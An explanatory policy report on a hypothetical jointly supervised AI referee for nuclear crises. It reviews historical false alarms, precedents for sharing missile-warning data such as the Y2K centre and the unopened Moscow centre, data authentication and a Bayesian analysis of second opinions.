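# Jointly supervised AI systems as neutral referees in nuclear crises

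## What an AI referee would do in a nuclear crisis

An AI referee is an AI system that rival nuclear states would consult in a crisis, either for a finding of fact or for a suggested way out. It would have no power over weapons. "Jointly supervised" means that the states build, test and run it under rules that no single member can change alone. "Neutral" means that it returns the same finding on the same facts, whichever state those facts favour. No such system exists, and no government or named expert appears to have proposed one. The idea responds to the old problem of false alarms. Warning systems have several times reported a harmless event, or a fault in their own wiring, as the start of a nuclear attack.

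### Crises, early warning and the clock

A nuclear crisis is a confrontation in which leaders have reason to fear that one side will use nuclear weapons. The usual example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet Union was shipping nuclear-capable missiles to Cuba, and almost all of President Kennedy's advisers wanted conventional air strikes on the Soviet positions, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*. Kennedy instead ordered a naval quarantine and negotiated privately with the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, offering to remove American missiles from Turkey and never to invade Cuba. He had time to negotiate, but *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) notes that leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate in some scenarios and only minutes in others.

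Missile flight times limit how long a president has to decide. A long-range missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). Detecting the launch, assessing it, reaching the president and sending out an order all take up part of that time. By analysts' estimates, that leaves the president under 10 minutes to take in the warning and decide how to respond.

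That figure applies only if a leader wants to retaliate before the incoming warheads destroy missiles and command posts on the ground. Defenders of the current American posture point out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* that the United States has forces that can survive a first strike and that nothing obliges a president to launch on warning. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, says in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) that Russia's standard procedure is to wait for detonations on its soil before retaliating. The deadline therefore depends on policy as well as missile flight time, and an outside opinion is worth much more to a government prepared to wait for it.

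Early warning consists of the satellites, radars and staff that detect missile launches and judge whether an attack is under way. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of an investigation for the Senate, describes the American system, and its outline still holds. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, then ground radars track the missile itself. Because the two kinds of sensor respond to different physical effects, something that causes a false reading in one should not cause one in the other. The data go to NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command in Colorado, and duty officers at four command posts confer over anything doubtful. If the NORAD commander thinks a threat is possible, a second conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a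 third would bring in the president.

Nearly every case stops at the first stage. In 1979 the duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 on detections of possible threats to North America. Hart and Goldwater counted four conferences at the second stage across 1979 and the first half of 1980. They found that none had ever been held at the third.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at four American command centres simultaneously showed a full-scale Soviet attack, as Wright (2015) describes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Somebody had mistakenly fed simulated attack data into the live warning computer, according to GAO's 1981 audit for Congress, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*. The Soviet leadership heard of the episode and complained to Washington about the "extreme danger" of false warnings, according to declassified files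 cited in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. One state's false alarm also endangers its rival, and this is the rival's best reason to help prevent it.

The next failure was smaller and is much better documented. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles on their way, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within a couple of minutes, bomber crews were starting their engines. Officers at the command posts soon concluded that the data were wrong, for three reasons that Hart and Goldwater list: the sensors themselves showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that passed NORAD's results on to the other posts. NORAD sent a constant test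 message with zeros in the space for the number of missiles, and the chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff had no display of what they were sending out.

Hart and Goldwater thought the human part of the system had worked, and denied that the country had been anywhere near war. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the night minute by minute and is less reassuring. NORAD gave an all-clear at 2:28 and assessed the data as false at 2:40. A duty officer nonetheless escalated to the second stage at 2:49, and two minutes later an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Strategic Air Command ended its alert at 2:58. Officers had direct sensor data showing no attack but still gave weight to a screen of random numbers, because their checklists didn't cover a machine that nobody trusted. Podvig asks the reader to imagine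 an AI-generated assessment on that screen. The two accounts are compatible, since nobody came close to launching but the alert still lasted half an hour after the all-clear.

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported first one American missile launch and eventually five. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker near Moscow that validated the system's warnings. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) concludes that sunlight probably caused the alarm. The satellite, the missile fields in Montana and the sun lay almost on one line that night, and high clouds could have reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors. Petrov had no way to know this, but he reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and relatively untested (Messmer, 2025, *What happens if AI goes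 nuclear?*). The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a very different angle.

The fourth alarm began on 25 January 1995, when a Norwegian–American team launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), its height and range looked to Russian radar officers much like those of a Trident II, an American submarine-launched missile. A single missile could plausibly have opened an attack, because one warhead exploding at high altitude could blind the radars. Norwegian authorities had told Russia about the launch campaign, as the Oslo Nuclear Project confirms, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. One Russian account in the Russia Matters collection adds that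 the notice gave the place of the launch but not the time, which depended on the weather. Officers ruled out an attack within minutes by tracking the rocket, which was heading away from Russia.

Western writers have called this the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Podvig rates the danger 3 out of 10, and finds it plausible that officials staged the famous scene with President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase the next day. His lower rating seems better supported, because he spoke to people who knew the system from inside, while the writers who consider it more dangerous assume that Russia would have fired on seeing a single missile.

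The alarms of 1980, 1983 and 1995 ended without a referee's help. The missing fact was in a different place each time. In 1980 it was inside NORAD's own building, and the fix was better equipment and a second display. In 1983 the Americans knew they had launched nothing, though Moscow might not have believed them. In 1995 Norway had already supplied the fact, but the Russian bureaucracy had mislaid it. A shared system could have added something in 1995, and in 1983 if the Soviet side had trusted the information it carried. It would have done little in 1980, because NORAD could find the broken chip by itself.

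### Three jobs under one name

A referee might establish facts, interpret signals or propose ways to de-escalate. A system could be good at one of these tasks and useless at another.

Finding facts means answering questions such as whether a missile left the water, whether an explosion at a depot was an accident, or whether an intruder got into a warning network. These questions have true answers, and instruments have usually recorded some of the evidence. The referee would need sensor readings from more than one state, advance notices of launches, and equipment logs. Some of the techniques are already under study for national use. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes using software to sort missiles from other objects by speed, shape and altitude, comparing a suspect heat signature with those of known missiles, and checking for odd sensor readings that point to a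 malfunction. For a launch, the answer is useful only if it arrives within two or three minutes, while an intrusion may take investigators days. Each government must believe that its rival has not doctored the data, but it can often check the finding afterwards, and a referee could build up a track record through such checks.

Interpreting signals is harder. The standard example is Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983. According to Brookings, NATO forces loaded dummy warheads onto aircraft. Soviet intelligence saw this but could not tell that the warheads were fake, and the Soviet side readied real ones. American intelligence noticed, and an Air Force general, Leonard Perroots, advised against responding in kind. Each side's observations were roughly accurate, but neither knew the other's purpose, which sensors cannot measure. To interpret such signals, an AI system would need records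 of past exercises, military doctrine and political intelligence, most of it secret. Agahi accepts that AI may be effective at detecting launches but doubts that it has the political and military context to judge whether a launch is a threat. The system would usually have hours or days to work, but a wrong interpretation may never be discovered, so a government would have no track record by which to judge the system.

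A proposal for stepping back has to be acceptable to both sides, as the deal over the missiles in Turkey was to Kennedy and Khrushchev, but it cannot be judged true or false. To draft one, the referee needs to know what each government would concede if it had to, which is the last thing that government wants its rival to learn. Both governments therefore have to trust the referee, as clients trust a go-between, not to leak what they tell it or favour either side. A government can also reject a proposal more easily than it can dismiss an unwelcome finding of fact.

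Older support for keeping the jobs apart comes from Hart and Goldwater, who advised that the people who decide whether an attack is happening should stay separate from those who decide how to respond, because both tasks arise under extreme pressure and call for different considerations. They admitted that this was an intuition with almost no formal study behind it. A shared referee has a further reason to keep them apart, because a government that resents the system's proposals will start to doubt its findings, which are the most important thing it provides.

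### One ambiguous launch

In a hypothetical case, states A and B have spent a week in a dispute at sea, and both have raised their alert levels. A's satellite detects a single rocket plume in waters where B's submarines patrol. If the target is A's capital, the missile will land in about 15 minutes.

In the first three minutes, A needs to know what its sensors have detected. The referee receives A's infrared track, B's file of launch notices and a radar track from a third state. It returns a short finding: one real missile, no sign of a sensor fault, a path that now bends away from A's territory, and a notice from B, dated three days earlier, of a test in that area. It also states its confidence and lists what it could not check. A's commanders would probably still order their bomber crews to the aircraft, as the Americans did in 1980, because that step is reversible and they could lose the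 bombers if the reassurance were false.

An hour later the missile has fallen into empty ocean, and A now wants to know why B went ahead with a delayed test during a confrontation and why two more of B's submarines have left port. The explanation could be bad weather, a deliberate threat or a rehearsal. The referee can compare the pattern with B's earlier tests and list which observations over the next day would favour each explanation. B's diplomats will blame the weather whether or not that is the real reason. The sensor data can't settle which explanation is right, and if the referee names one anyway, the losing side will call the referee biased.

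By the second day A has dispersed its bombers and B has raised its alert again in response. The referee might now help by proposing that B postpone its next test and hand over tracking data from the first, while A brings half its bombers home within the same six hours and each side watches the other. To suggest such terms, the referee has to know roughly what A and B would accept, and neither will want to tell it.

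Of the three, the finding of fact rests on the best evidence but has the least time to make a difference. It also needs a place in A's procedures. On 3 June 1980, the officers got a correct answer from NORAD, their own side's warning command, within three minutes, but the alert continued. Another correct answer, from a machine that A shares with its rival, would not have ended the alert any sooner unless the officers' checklist had included instructions for using it.

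### What kind of machine, and where it would stand

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers train the model by running examples through it and repeatedly adjusting the weights until the outputs are closer to what they want. When the model is run, it computes an output from new material, normally with the weights fixed. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, learns mainly from text and produces text. Messmer contrasts such neural networks with older rules-based systems, which follow a fixed logic and give the same result each time. It is hard to establish why a neural network produced a given output. Training also needs many examples, and there have been few nuclear crises. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this shortage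 is a common worry about using AI for nuclear decisions at all.

Most writing on AI and nuclear weapons concerns systems that a single state builds into its own nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), rather than a neutral referee. NC3 comprises the people and systems through which a state decides on and orders nuclear use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the subject reports that, by some estimates, the American version has 250 component systems. Su and colleagues write that AI is or might be used in NC3 for warning, targeting and decision support. The government that owns such an aid tests it in private, gives it state secrets and sends the output up its own chain of command. Agahi reports that Northrop Grumman, for instance, was developing machine-learning software in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force.

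A referee would be separate from every member's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. It would use only information the members agreed to give it, and it would send all of them the same finding at the same time. It would have no connection to weapons and no part in an order to fire, unlike the kind of system Presidents Biden and Xi ruled out in 2024, which would have authority over a launch.

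The separation is incomplete. Shanahan warns that AI systems well outside NC3 can still shape what leaders believe about a crisis, sometimes without the leaders knowing it, and that people under stress tend to over-trust machines. This applies directly to a referee, whose purpose is to shape what leaders believe. Keeping it away from the weapons prevents the worst failure, but it could still make the serious mistake of giving two frightened governments a wrong finding, stated with confidence, at the same time.

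### Where the idea comes from

The design combines four older ideas. The first is a shared warning centre, where officers of rival states would watch launch data side by side. The second is AI as a trusted third party, where a model works on several parties' secrets and reveals only an agreed answer. The third is AI that helps human mediators. The fourth, and the most similar to this design, is software that double-checks an alarm.

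In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, Sankaran (2019) began with Petrov and Perroots, two officers who went against what the evidence seemed to demand. He argued that American early warning already handles the speed and volume of data well, so AI would improve it only a little there. He thought leaders in the worst moment lack someone to argue that no attack is happening. He proposed giving that role to an algorithm that would test an alert from several angles and learn from past false alarms.

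Sankaran had in mind an aid for one country's decision-makers. It is designed to argue for restraint, so sharing it with a second country would not make it a neutral referee. A state planning a surprise attack would want its victim to have such an adviser. A neutral system would have to be as ready to report a real attack as a false alarm, and each member would have to accept that its own sensors and notices might help prove that an attack is real. Training material is also scarce, since perhaps a dozen past false alarms have a good public record, and almost all of them come from two countries.

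Diplomacy has so far focused on rules for each state's own systems, which is a much smaller step than owning one jointly. From January 2022 to December 2024, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group ran a dialogue on nuclear risk among experts from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, with support from the Future of Life Institute (2025). The institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain*, a policy brief that drew on the dialogue, suggests joint political declarations by the five governments as the basis for an international framework on AI in NC3.

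## The warning data states would have to share

An AI referee would need sensor data to find out whether somebody has launched a missile, and the armed forces of the rival states own most of the sensors. Any government that hands over such data also shows its rival what its sensors can detect. The United States and Russia shared some warning data for a few weeks in Colorado, but failed to set up a permanent arrangement in Moscow. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests shares sensor data every day, but that data is much less militarily sensitive.

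### Which sensors see what

Early warning of a missile launch comes from infrared satellites and ground radars. A control station at Buckley, Colorado, turns American satellite data into event reports. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026), which draws on a 2011 military instruction that the United States released with redactions, lists the main American radar sites as Alaska, California, Cape Cod, Greenland and England. Two of those sites are on allied soil and Canada helps run NORAD, so Washington would probably have to consult its allies before sharing the data with Moscow or Beijing. Russia's Aerospace Forces run its warning radars. The general in charge of the Russian warning system claimed on the radio that it guarantees "tens of minutes" of warning, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Exports Its Missile Early Warning Knowhow to China*, but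 outsiders have little means of checking this.

A nuclear detonation leaves more traces than a missile launch. The United States has dedicated detonation sensors in space, which feed the same command centres as the launch data. An explosion also shakes the ground, sends pressure waves through air or water and may release radioactive particles, and many countries own instruments that record these effects. A referee could therefore get good evidence of a detonation from stations that neither rival controls, which it mostly could not do for a launch.

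Evidence of a mobilisation is scattered across photographs of submarine berths and bomber bases, radar plots of aircraft, and intercepted radio traffic. Governments hold the best of it, though commercial satellites now photograph many of the same bases. States have shared some data of this kind before. *Clouds of Suspicion* (Loukianova, 2016) examines how NATO states and Russia cooperated after the Cold War on watching military activity from the air and exchanging air traffic data.

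### Raw data, a summary or a bare answer

Raw infrared images would let the referee redo the analysis and look for sunlight on clouds or a failing detector. They would also show a rival how faint a rocket plume the satellite can detect and where its view is poor, which would help anyone planning a surprise launch.

A filtered summary gives away less. In 2012 a working group led by Stephen Hadley, a former American national security adviser, together with a former head of Russian foreign intelligence and a former German defence minister, proposed that NATO and Russia pool their missile-warning data. Jointly staffed centres would receive the data in real time (Carnegie Endowment, 2012), after each side had passed its satellite and radar data through its own filters. "We would talk about what is being screened out," Hadley said in an interview carried by the Taipei Times, so that the other side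 would know what it was not getting. The plan was for missile defence, and each side would have kept control of its own interceptors.

A cautious government might offer no more than a yes or no. Suppose state A asks whether state B's satellites saw a launch in one patch of ocean between 02:25 and 02:30. A "no" reveals almost nothing about the satellites, but it is of little use to A unless A knows they were watching that patch. According to Hayes, American operators rate a sensor system green, the top grade, when it covers at least 75 percent of the area a threat could come from. Even a green system may therefore leave a quarter of that area unwatched. To make its "no" useful, B would have to disclose what its satellites covered, and gaps in coverage are what B would most want to hide. Techniques for computing on secret data might ease this problem by letting a machine check the coverage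 without showing it to anyone.

### Colorado, December 1999

The first precedent grew out of the Year 2000 computer problem. Older software stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that it would read 2000 as 1900. The worry was that a warning system, most likely the decaying Russian one, would stop detecting launches or report a false attack. Nobody serious expected missiles to launch themselves. On 13 September 1999 the American and Russian defence ministers signed an agreement to set up the Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado (Kozaryn, 1999, *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data*).

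It occupied a room on the second floor of an office building just inside the base gates, with a telephone line to Moscow. Each crew consisted of three American officers, three Russian officers and two American translators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000), and the crews kept watch around the clock. Their screens showed data from long-range radars and heat-sensing satellites, according to The Washington Times (1999), but NORAD processed the data before passing them on. The crews were to share seven facts about any launch: when and where the missile took off, its direction, when and where it would land, the type of booster, and whether there was one missile or several.

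All the electronic data came from American systems. Washington had wanted both countries' systems to send data to the room, but Russian officials refused to reveal their system's strengths and weaknesses, an American defence official said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*. Russia could choose to report by telephone what it saw. Some analysts suspected that Russia was hiding how far its system had decayed since the Soviet collapse.

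Nineteen Russian officers came to the centre. Nobody detected an unexpected ballistic missile launch anywhere that night, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions*. The centre did observe one real attack, in which Russian troops fired three Scuds, which are short-range missiles, into Chechnya. The satellites that detected them had been upgraded since the Gulf War to pick up such small rockets, according to Nextgov's *Koskinen says U.S. all clear for now; Russian scud a Y2K dud* (1999). The centre's rules did not cover the Scud launches because they applied only to launches of 500 kilometres or more.

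The centre is a precedent for rival officers sitting at the same screens, but only during a calm fortnight and with one side supplying the data. No one there had to persuade Moscow to disbelieve a Russian alarm because of what an American display showed. The centre also nearly failed to open, because Russia broke off the talks in March 1999 when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia, and Russia returned only after months of American prodding. The talks stopped when relations were at their worst, which is when a referee would be most needed.

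### The centre in Moscow that never opened

Presidents Clinton and Putin signed an agreement on 4 June 2000 to establish a permanent version, the Joint Data Exchange Center, to which both countries would now supply data. The White House's *Agreement on the Establishment of a Joint Warning Center* (2000) called the center the first permanent joint operation to involve military personnel from both countries.

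The full text, the White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000), is the most detailed plan for sharing warning data that rivals have ever published. Each side would send processed reports of the launches it detected, "near real time, if possible", without saying which satellite or radar the data came from. The report had a fixed format:

- launch time, to the minute;
- launch position, to one minute of latitude and longitude, which is under two kilometres;
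- the broad class of missile;
- launch direction, to the nearest degree;
- the area and time of impact, where known;
- one missile or several.

This level of detail is coarse, whether by design or by accident. Over a flight of 8,000 kilometres, a one-degree change in launch direction shifts the landing point by roughly 100 kilometres. That is enough to distinguish a missile heading for Moscow from one heading out to sea, but it reveals little about how precisely the sensor can measure.

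Coverage would have grown in phases. At first, each side would report launches of both sides' long-range missiles and most of their space rockets. Later they would add missiles with a range above 1,500 kilometres. In the last phase they would add other countries' missiles heading towards either of them, and any foreign launch that might confuse the other side. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 might not have counted in the first phase, because the agreement defined a space launch vehicle as a rocket that delivers an object into orbit or outer space, and a research rocket goes up and falls straight back.

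The staffing plan called for 16 Americans and 81 Russians, but 50 of the Russians were guards and others were cooks or cleaners. In the watch room, each country had twelve officers, working in pairs, and the two heads had equal rights. A Joint Commission above them made all decisions by agreement. If it could not agree within 30 days, the question went to the two governments.

The gaps in the agreement matter as much to anyone designing a referee as its rules do. One of the centre's three tasks was to resolve "ambiguous situations" in the warning data, which is close to what a referee would do. The agreement left the procedure for this to the Joint Commission. It also left open how the parties would certify the centre's hardware and software, who would pay tax on imported equipment, and who would be liable for damage. Construction could not begin until the parties settled the liability question.

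It never got one in time. According to a 2001 report, which Fox News (2015) has online under a later date, the project was stuck on Russia's demand that the Americans pay taxes on their equipment and accept liability for the building work. American officials did not want to set a precedent for other projects. In 2006 the two governments settled the same kind of dispute for a plutonium programme, which raised hopes for the centre. Then in 2007 two Russian officials linked the centre's future to the ten missile interceptors that Washington planned to put in Poland, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*. They did not want to expose technical details of Russia's warning system to a country that was building missile defences nearby.

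Eight years after the signing, lawyers from the two sides were still meeting, according to a leaked State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008). The American side listed things that could go wrong, including a drunken visitor wrecking the computers and an accident in the car park. The Russians provisionally agreed that the governments would not sue each other, but would not extend the same protection to American building contractors. The centre remained a paper agreement, according to Small Wars Journal's *Missile Defense, The Future of Arms Control, and the Three-Body Problem* (2026).

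Taxes and liability probably explain the first delays, but are unlikely to explain all of them. Two governments that badly wanted the centre could have split the bill for a small building, and they had already settled such questions for the plutonium programme. More likely, neither wanted it enough, and after 2007 Russia also had a strategic reason to hold back.

### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide monitoring network. The plan calls for 170 seismic stations, 11 that listen for sound waves in the oceans, 60 that listen for very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles. Host states own or look after the stations on their territory. *Putting the CTBT into practice* reports that the data travel to a centre in Vienna, and from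 there to member states, in near real time. The technologies also fill gaps in each other's coverage. Where the ocean sensors work poorly, as in the Arctic, seismometers on land can pick up vibrations that pass from the sea into the ground.

The data centre in Vienna locates events and can filter out those that look natural, but each government judges for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. The protocol in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (2023) distinguishes standard products for everybody from services to individual states, such as screening events by a state's own criteria. Under the treaty, a government with doubts should consult the other state directly or through the organisation, as the Alva Myrdal Centre's *CTBT* explains.

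This is the only one of the three precedents that lasted, and it was easier than a launch-warning system would be. A seismometer that records an explosion abroad also records earthquakes, and its sensitivity is not much of a military secret. The network can also be slower, because no president has to wait for it before deciding whether to retaliate. Seismic waves need around ten minutes to cross an ocean, and radioactive particles may take days to reach a sampler.

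A referee could still divide the work this way, collecting and checking data for all members and leaving each to draw its own conclusion. Governments would accept this more readily than a single finding. But it would be less useful during an alert, when officers already have data and lack a source they trust to tell them what the data mean.

### Proving that the data are genuine

Authentication checks that a shared device or data stream is genuine and works as claimed. The basic tool for authenticating a stream of sensor data is the digital signature. The station's computer first runs each batch of readings through a hash function, which reduces any amount of data to a short number that changes if even one digit of the data changes. It then combines that number with a private key, a secret held only at the station, to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm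 that the signature fits the data, but cannot use that key to produce a new signature.

A simpler method gives sender and receiver the same secret key. Mukhortova, writing about test-ban inspections, compares this method with signatures and notes that a sender who signs data cannot later deny having sent it. If rivals A and B share one key, A can check B's readings but could also forge them, and B can disown an awkward reading by blaming A. Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, recommended public-key signatures for monitoring by many states in its 1996 paper *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*. Draelos, in *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, added that operators should also sign the commands they send to a station, protect the sensors against tampering, and keep a short archive of the data on site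 so that investigators can compare what the station recorded with what arrived.

A signature cannot show that the sensor measured something real. Somebody could shake the seismometer, or cut the cable and feed in false readings before the computer signs them. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes defences against this, starting with a locked vault or cabinet that has a switch to register any intrusion. Analysts also watch for sudden changes in a station's background noise and compare its signals with the rest of the network. A large earthquake should appear at every station within range, so a station that misses it, or records it at the wrong moment, draws attention. This comparison is important because station operators also handle the keys. In April 2026 the CTBTO was still teaching them to generate key pairs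 and install certificates themselves.

Data from warning satellites are harder to verify. Russian inspectors cannot secure an American satellite against tampering, so a signature on its data proves only that the United States sent them. That could help investigators establish afterwards what each state told the referee. Checking the data against other sensors would work better, because both countries' satellites see many of the same space launches and missile tests, and a referee could compare their reports every month. But a state that passed all these checks could still send false data on the day it attacks.

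### What a second opinion is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a new report should change a belief. In its simplest form, the odds of an attack after a report equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the report is if there is an attack than if there is none. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose the odds that an attack is under way on a quiet day are 1 to 1,000. A's warning system then raises a type of alarm that is 100 times more likely during an attack than otherwise. The odds rise to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. Now an independent source reports that it saw no launch. If that source misses 2% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of cases without an attack, its report is about 50 times more likely when there is no attack (99% against 2%). The odds fall to about 1 to 500, a probability of about 0.2%.

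In a crisis, A's leaders may start from odds of 1 to 10 that missiles are on their way. The same alarm then takes them to 10 to 1, about 91%, and the same reassurance brings them down to 1 to 5, about 17%. The second opinion therefore lowers their estimate by more percentage points in a crisis, but it still leaves them with a one-in-six chance of an attack. At that probability, they would be unlikely either to launch or to stand their forces down.

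| Probability of attack (illustrative) | Quiet day | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | 0.1% | 9% |
| After A's own alarm | 9% | 91% |
| Then an independent source sees no launch | 0.2% | 17% |
| Then a referee repeats what A's own sensors show | 9% | 91% |
| Then B's sensors report no launch, but an attacking B would fake this half the time | 5% | 84% |

The calculation depends on the referee's evidence being independent of A's. If the referee works from the same satellite that raised the alarm, sunlight that A's software mistakes for a launch will probably mislead the referee too, and its answer adds almost nothing. A false confirmation is the greater danger. In the quiet-day case, the probability of a launch after the alarm is 9%. If a truly independent second source then reports a launch, the probability rises to about 91%. If that source shares enough of A's equipment to repeat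 half of A's false alarms, the probability should rise only to about 16%. Leaders who do not know whether the second source is independent could badly misjudge the threat, and they might not think to ask when the machine has the authority of two governments.

An independent check can come from a state's own sensors. When training data appeared as a Soviet attack on American screens in November 1979, officials looked at the raw data from the warning satellites, and none of them showed a launch, as Forden and colleagues relate. This check worked because the fault was in a computer downstream of the satellites. A referee adds most for a country whose own coverage is thin, as Russia's was in 1999, and less for one that already has satellites and radars that fail in different ways.

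### When the witness is also the suspect

The last row of the table quantifies an old objection. In the 2001 report, Geoffrey Forden of MIT argued that the Moscow centre would not work because Russian officers would not rely on American information when relations were tense. He wanted Washington to help Russia repair its own warning system instead. Pavel Felgenhauer, a Russian military analyst, made a similar point about a later plan for Poland to share radar data with Russia. In the Jamestown Foundation's *Poland, Norway and Turkey to Share Early Warning Radar Data with Russia*, he wrote that the Russian military would probably suspect deception.

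A simple calculation supports them. B's report of "no launch seen" is strong evidence only if B would not send it while attacking, and an attacker has good reason to send reassuring data. If A thinks there is an even chance that an attacking B would fake its report, the reassurance is only about twice as likely without an attack as with one, and A's estimate of the probability of an attack in the crisis falls from 91% to 84%. Better cryptography would not change this, because B would sign the false data with its genuine key. A sensor that B cannot tamper with would help, such as a satellite or radar belonging to a third state that both sides trust.

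A state with no plan to attack may also withhold data. It may want to hide a satellite that has just failed, or gaps in its radar coverage while its rival's submarines are at sea, or it may think that uncertainty restrains the other side. A Small Wars Journal article proposes a data exchange centre for the United States, Russia and eventually China, but concedes that Beijing sees Western calls for openness as a way of probing its capabilities and, with a smaller arsenal, treats silence as leverage. A state could also shape the data it shares without falsifying it, for example by using a filter that normally hides only a sensor's accuracy to hide a track as well for one night.

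Still, governments have kept notifying each other of missile launches when relations were bad. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests. Russia said it would keep sending these notices even after it suspended its part in the New START arms treaty during the war in Ukraine, according to *Pursuing A Missile Pre-Launch Notification Agreement with China* (Maloney, 2024). Russia and China have had a similar agreement since 2009, and in September 2024 China warned Washington a day before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific. Such notices protect the sender from a mistaken reaction without revealing anything about its sensors. Governments would have to disclose less to a referee that ran on these notices and third-party sensors than to one that needed their satellite data.

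### Sharing the procedures first

Hayes, who directs the Nautilus Institute, a research group on nuclear and energy policy, suggests starting with the rules each military follows for handling a warning, which are even less sensitive. He calls this a "necessary and minimum starting point" if nuclear states are to meet their duty under the laws of war to do everything possible to avoid a nuclear war. He complains that adversaries, and often allies, don't know the terms in the American instruction, so the people who operate these systems have no common language for discussing an error.

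The instruction contains much that a rival would want to understand. American procedures require "unambiguous" information for warnings of attacks on the homeland, but regional commanders have so little time that they accept more false warnings in exchange for speed. Both systems use the same satellites. In peacetime, an operator in the regional system must take two separate actions to send a missile report, which helps prevent accidental releases, but a site commander can drop the second action in a crisis. False reports may therefore become more likely when they are most dangerous. The instruction also names expected errors, such as a report of a missile that never flew or a single missile reported twice under different track numbers.

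Hayes thinks the insistence on unambiguous information may be close to delusional, given how often real data are degraded. He also notes that the instruction dates from 2011 and may have been replaced since. One government can begin his proposal alone, and the United States partly has, though only because a researcher filed a freedom of information request. But an attacker who knows what makes operators dismiss a report could try to make a real attack look like that. Governments could avoid most of this problem by publishing the definitions and the list of known errors, but not the thresholds.

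A referee would need at least that much. In the Bayes example, the alarm was 100 times more likely under attack, but that ratio depends on the procedure that produces the warning. A regional warning that one operator sent with a single keystroke should have a much lower ratio than a homeland warning that both satellites and radar support. If A doesn't specify which kind of warning it is sending, the referee will give it the wrong weight, even when every sensor is working and nobody is lying.

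## Using secret information without revealing it

States often refuse to show a rival the facts that would settle a crisis. State B could prove that a launch was a test by handing over the flight plan, but the plan also describes a missile that B relies on for deterrence. B could also make its report of seeing no launch more convincing to state A by revealing its satellite coverage, but it would want to keep that secret too. An AI referee would have to analyze such material and release a conclusion while revealing almost nothing else. Arms inspectors have been trying to do this with warheads for decades, using much simpler machines.

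### Measuring a warhead behind a screen

If a treaty requires a state to dismantle warheads, inspectors have to check that each one is real, because the state could hand over a dummy and keep the weapon. But the radiation that identifies a warhead also reveals details of its design. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes the usual solution, an information barrier, which is electronics or software that takes in the classified measurement and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. Even so, fear of leaks has kept states from checking warheads for more than fifty years, according to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018).

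Rivals have used a cruder radiation check on missiles. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told the two apart with a neutron detector, which worked because the missiles carried different arrangements of warheads.

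In the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked out how the agency could verify plutonium from dismantled weapons while keeping its shape and composition secret. A device behind an information barrier would check a few agreed properties, such as whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than a set amount. The three parties also drafted a model agreement, but they never put it or the method into operation.

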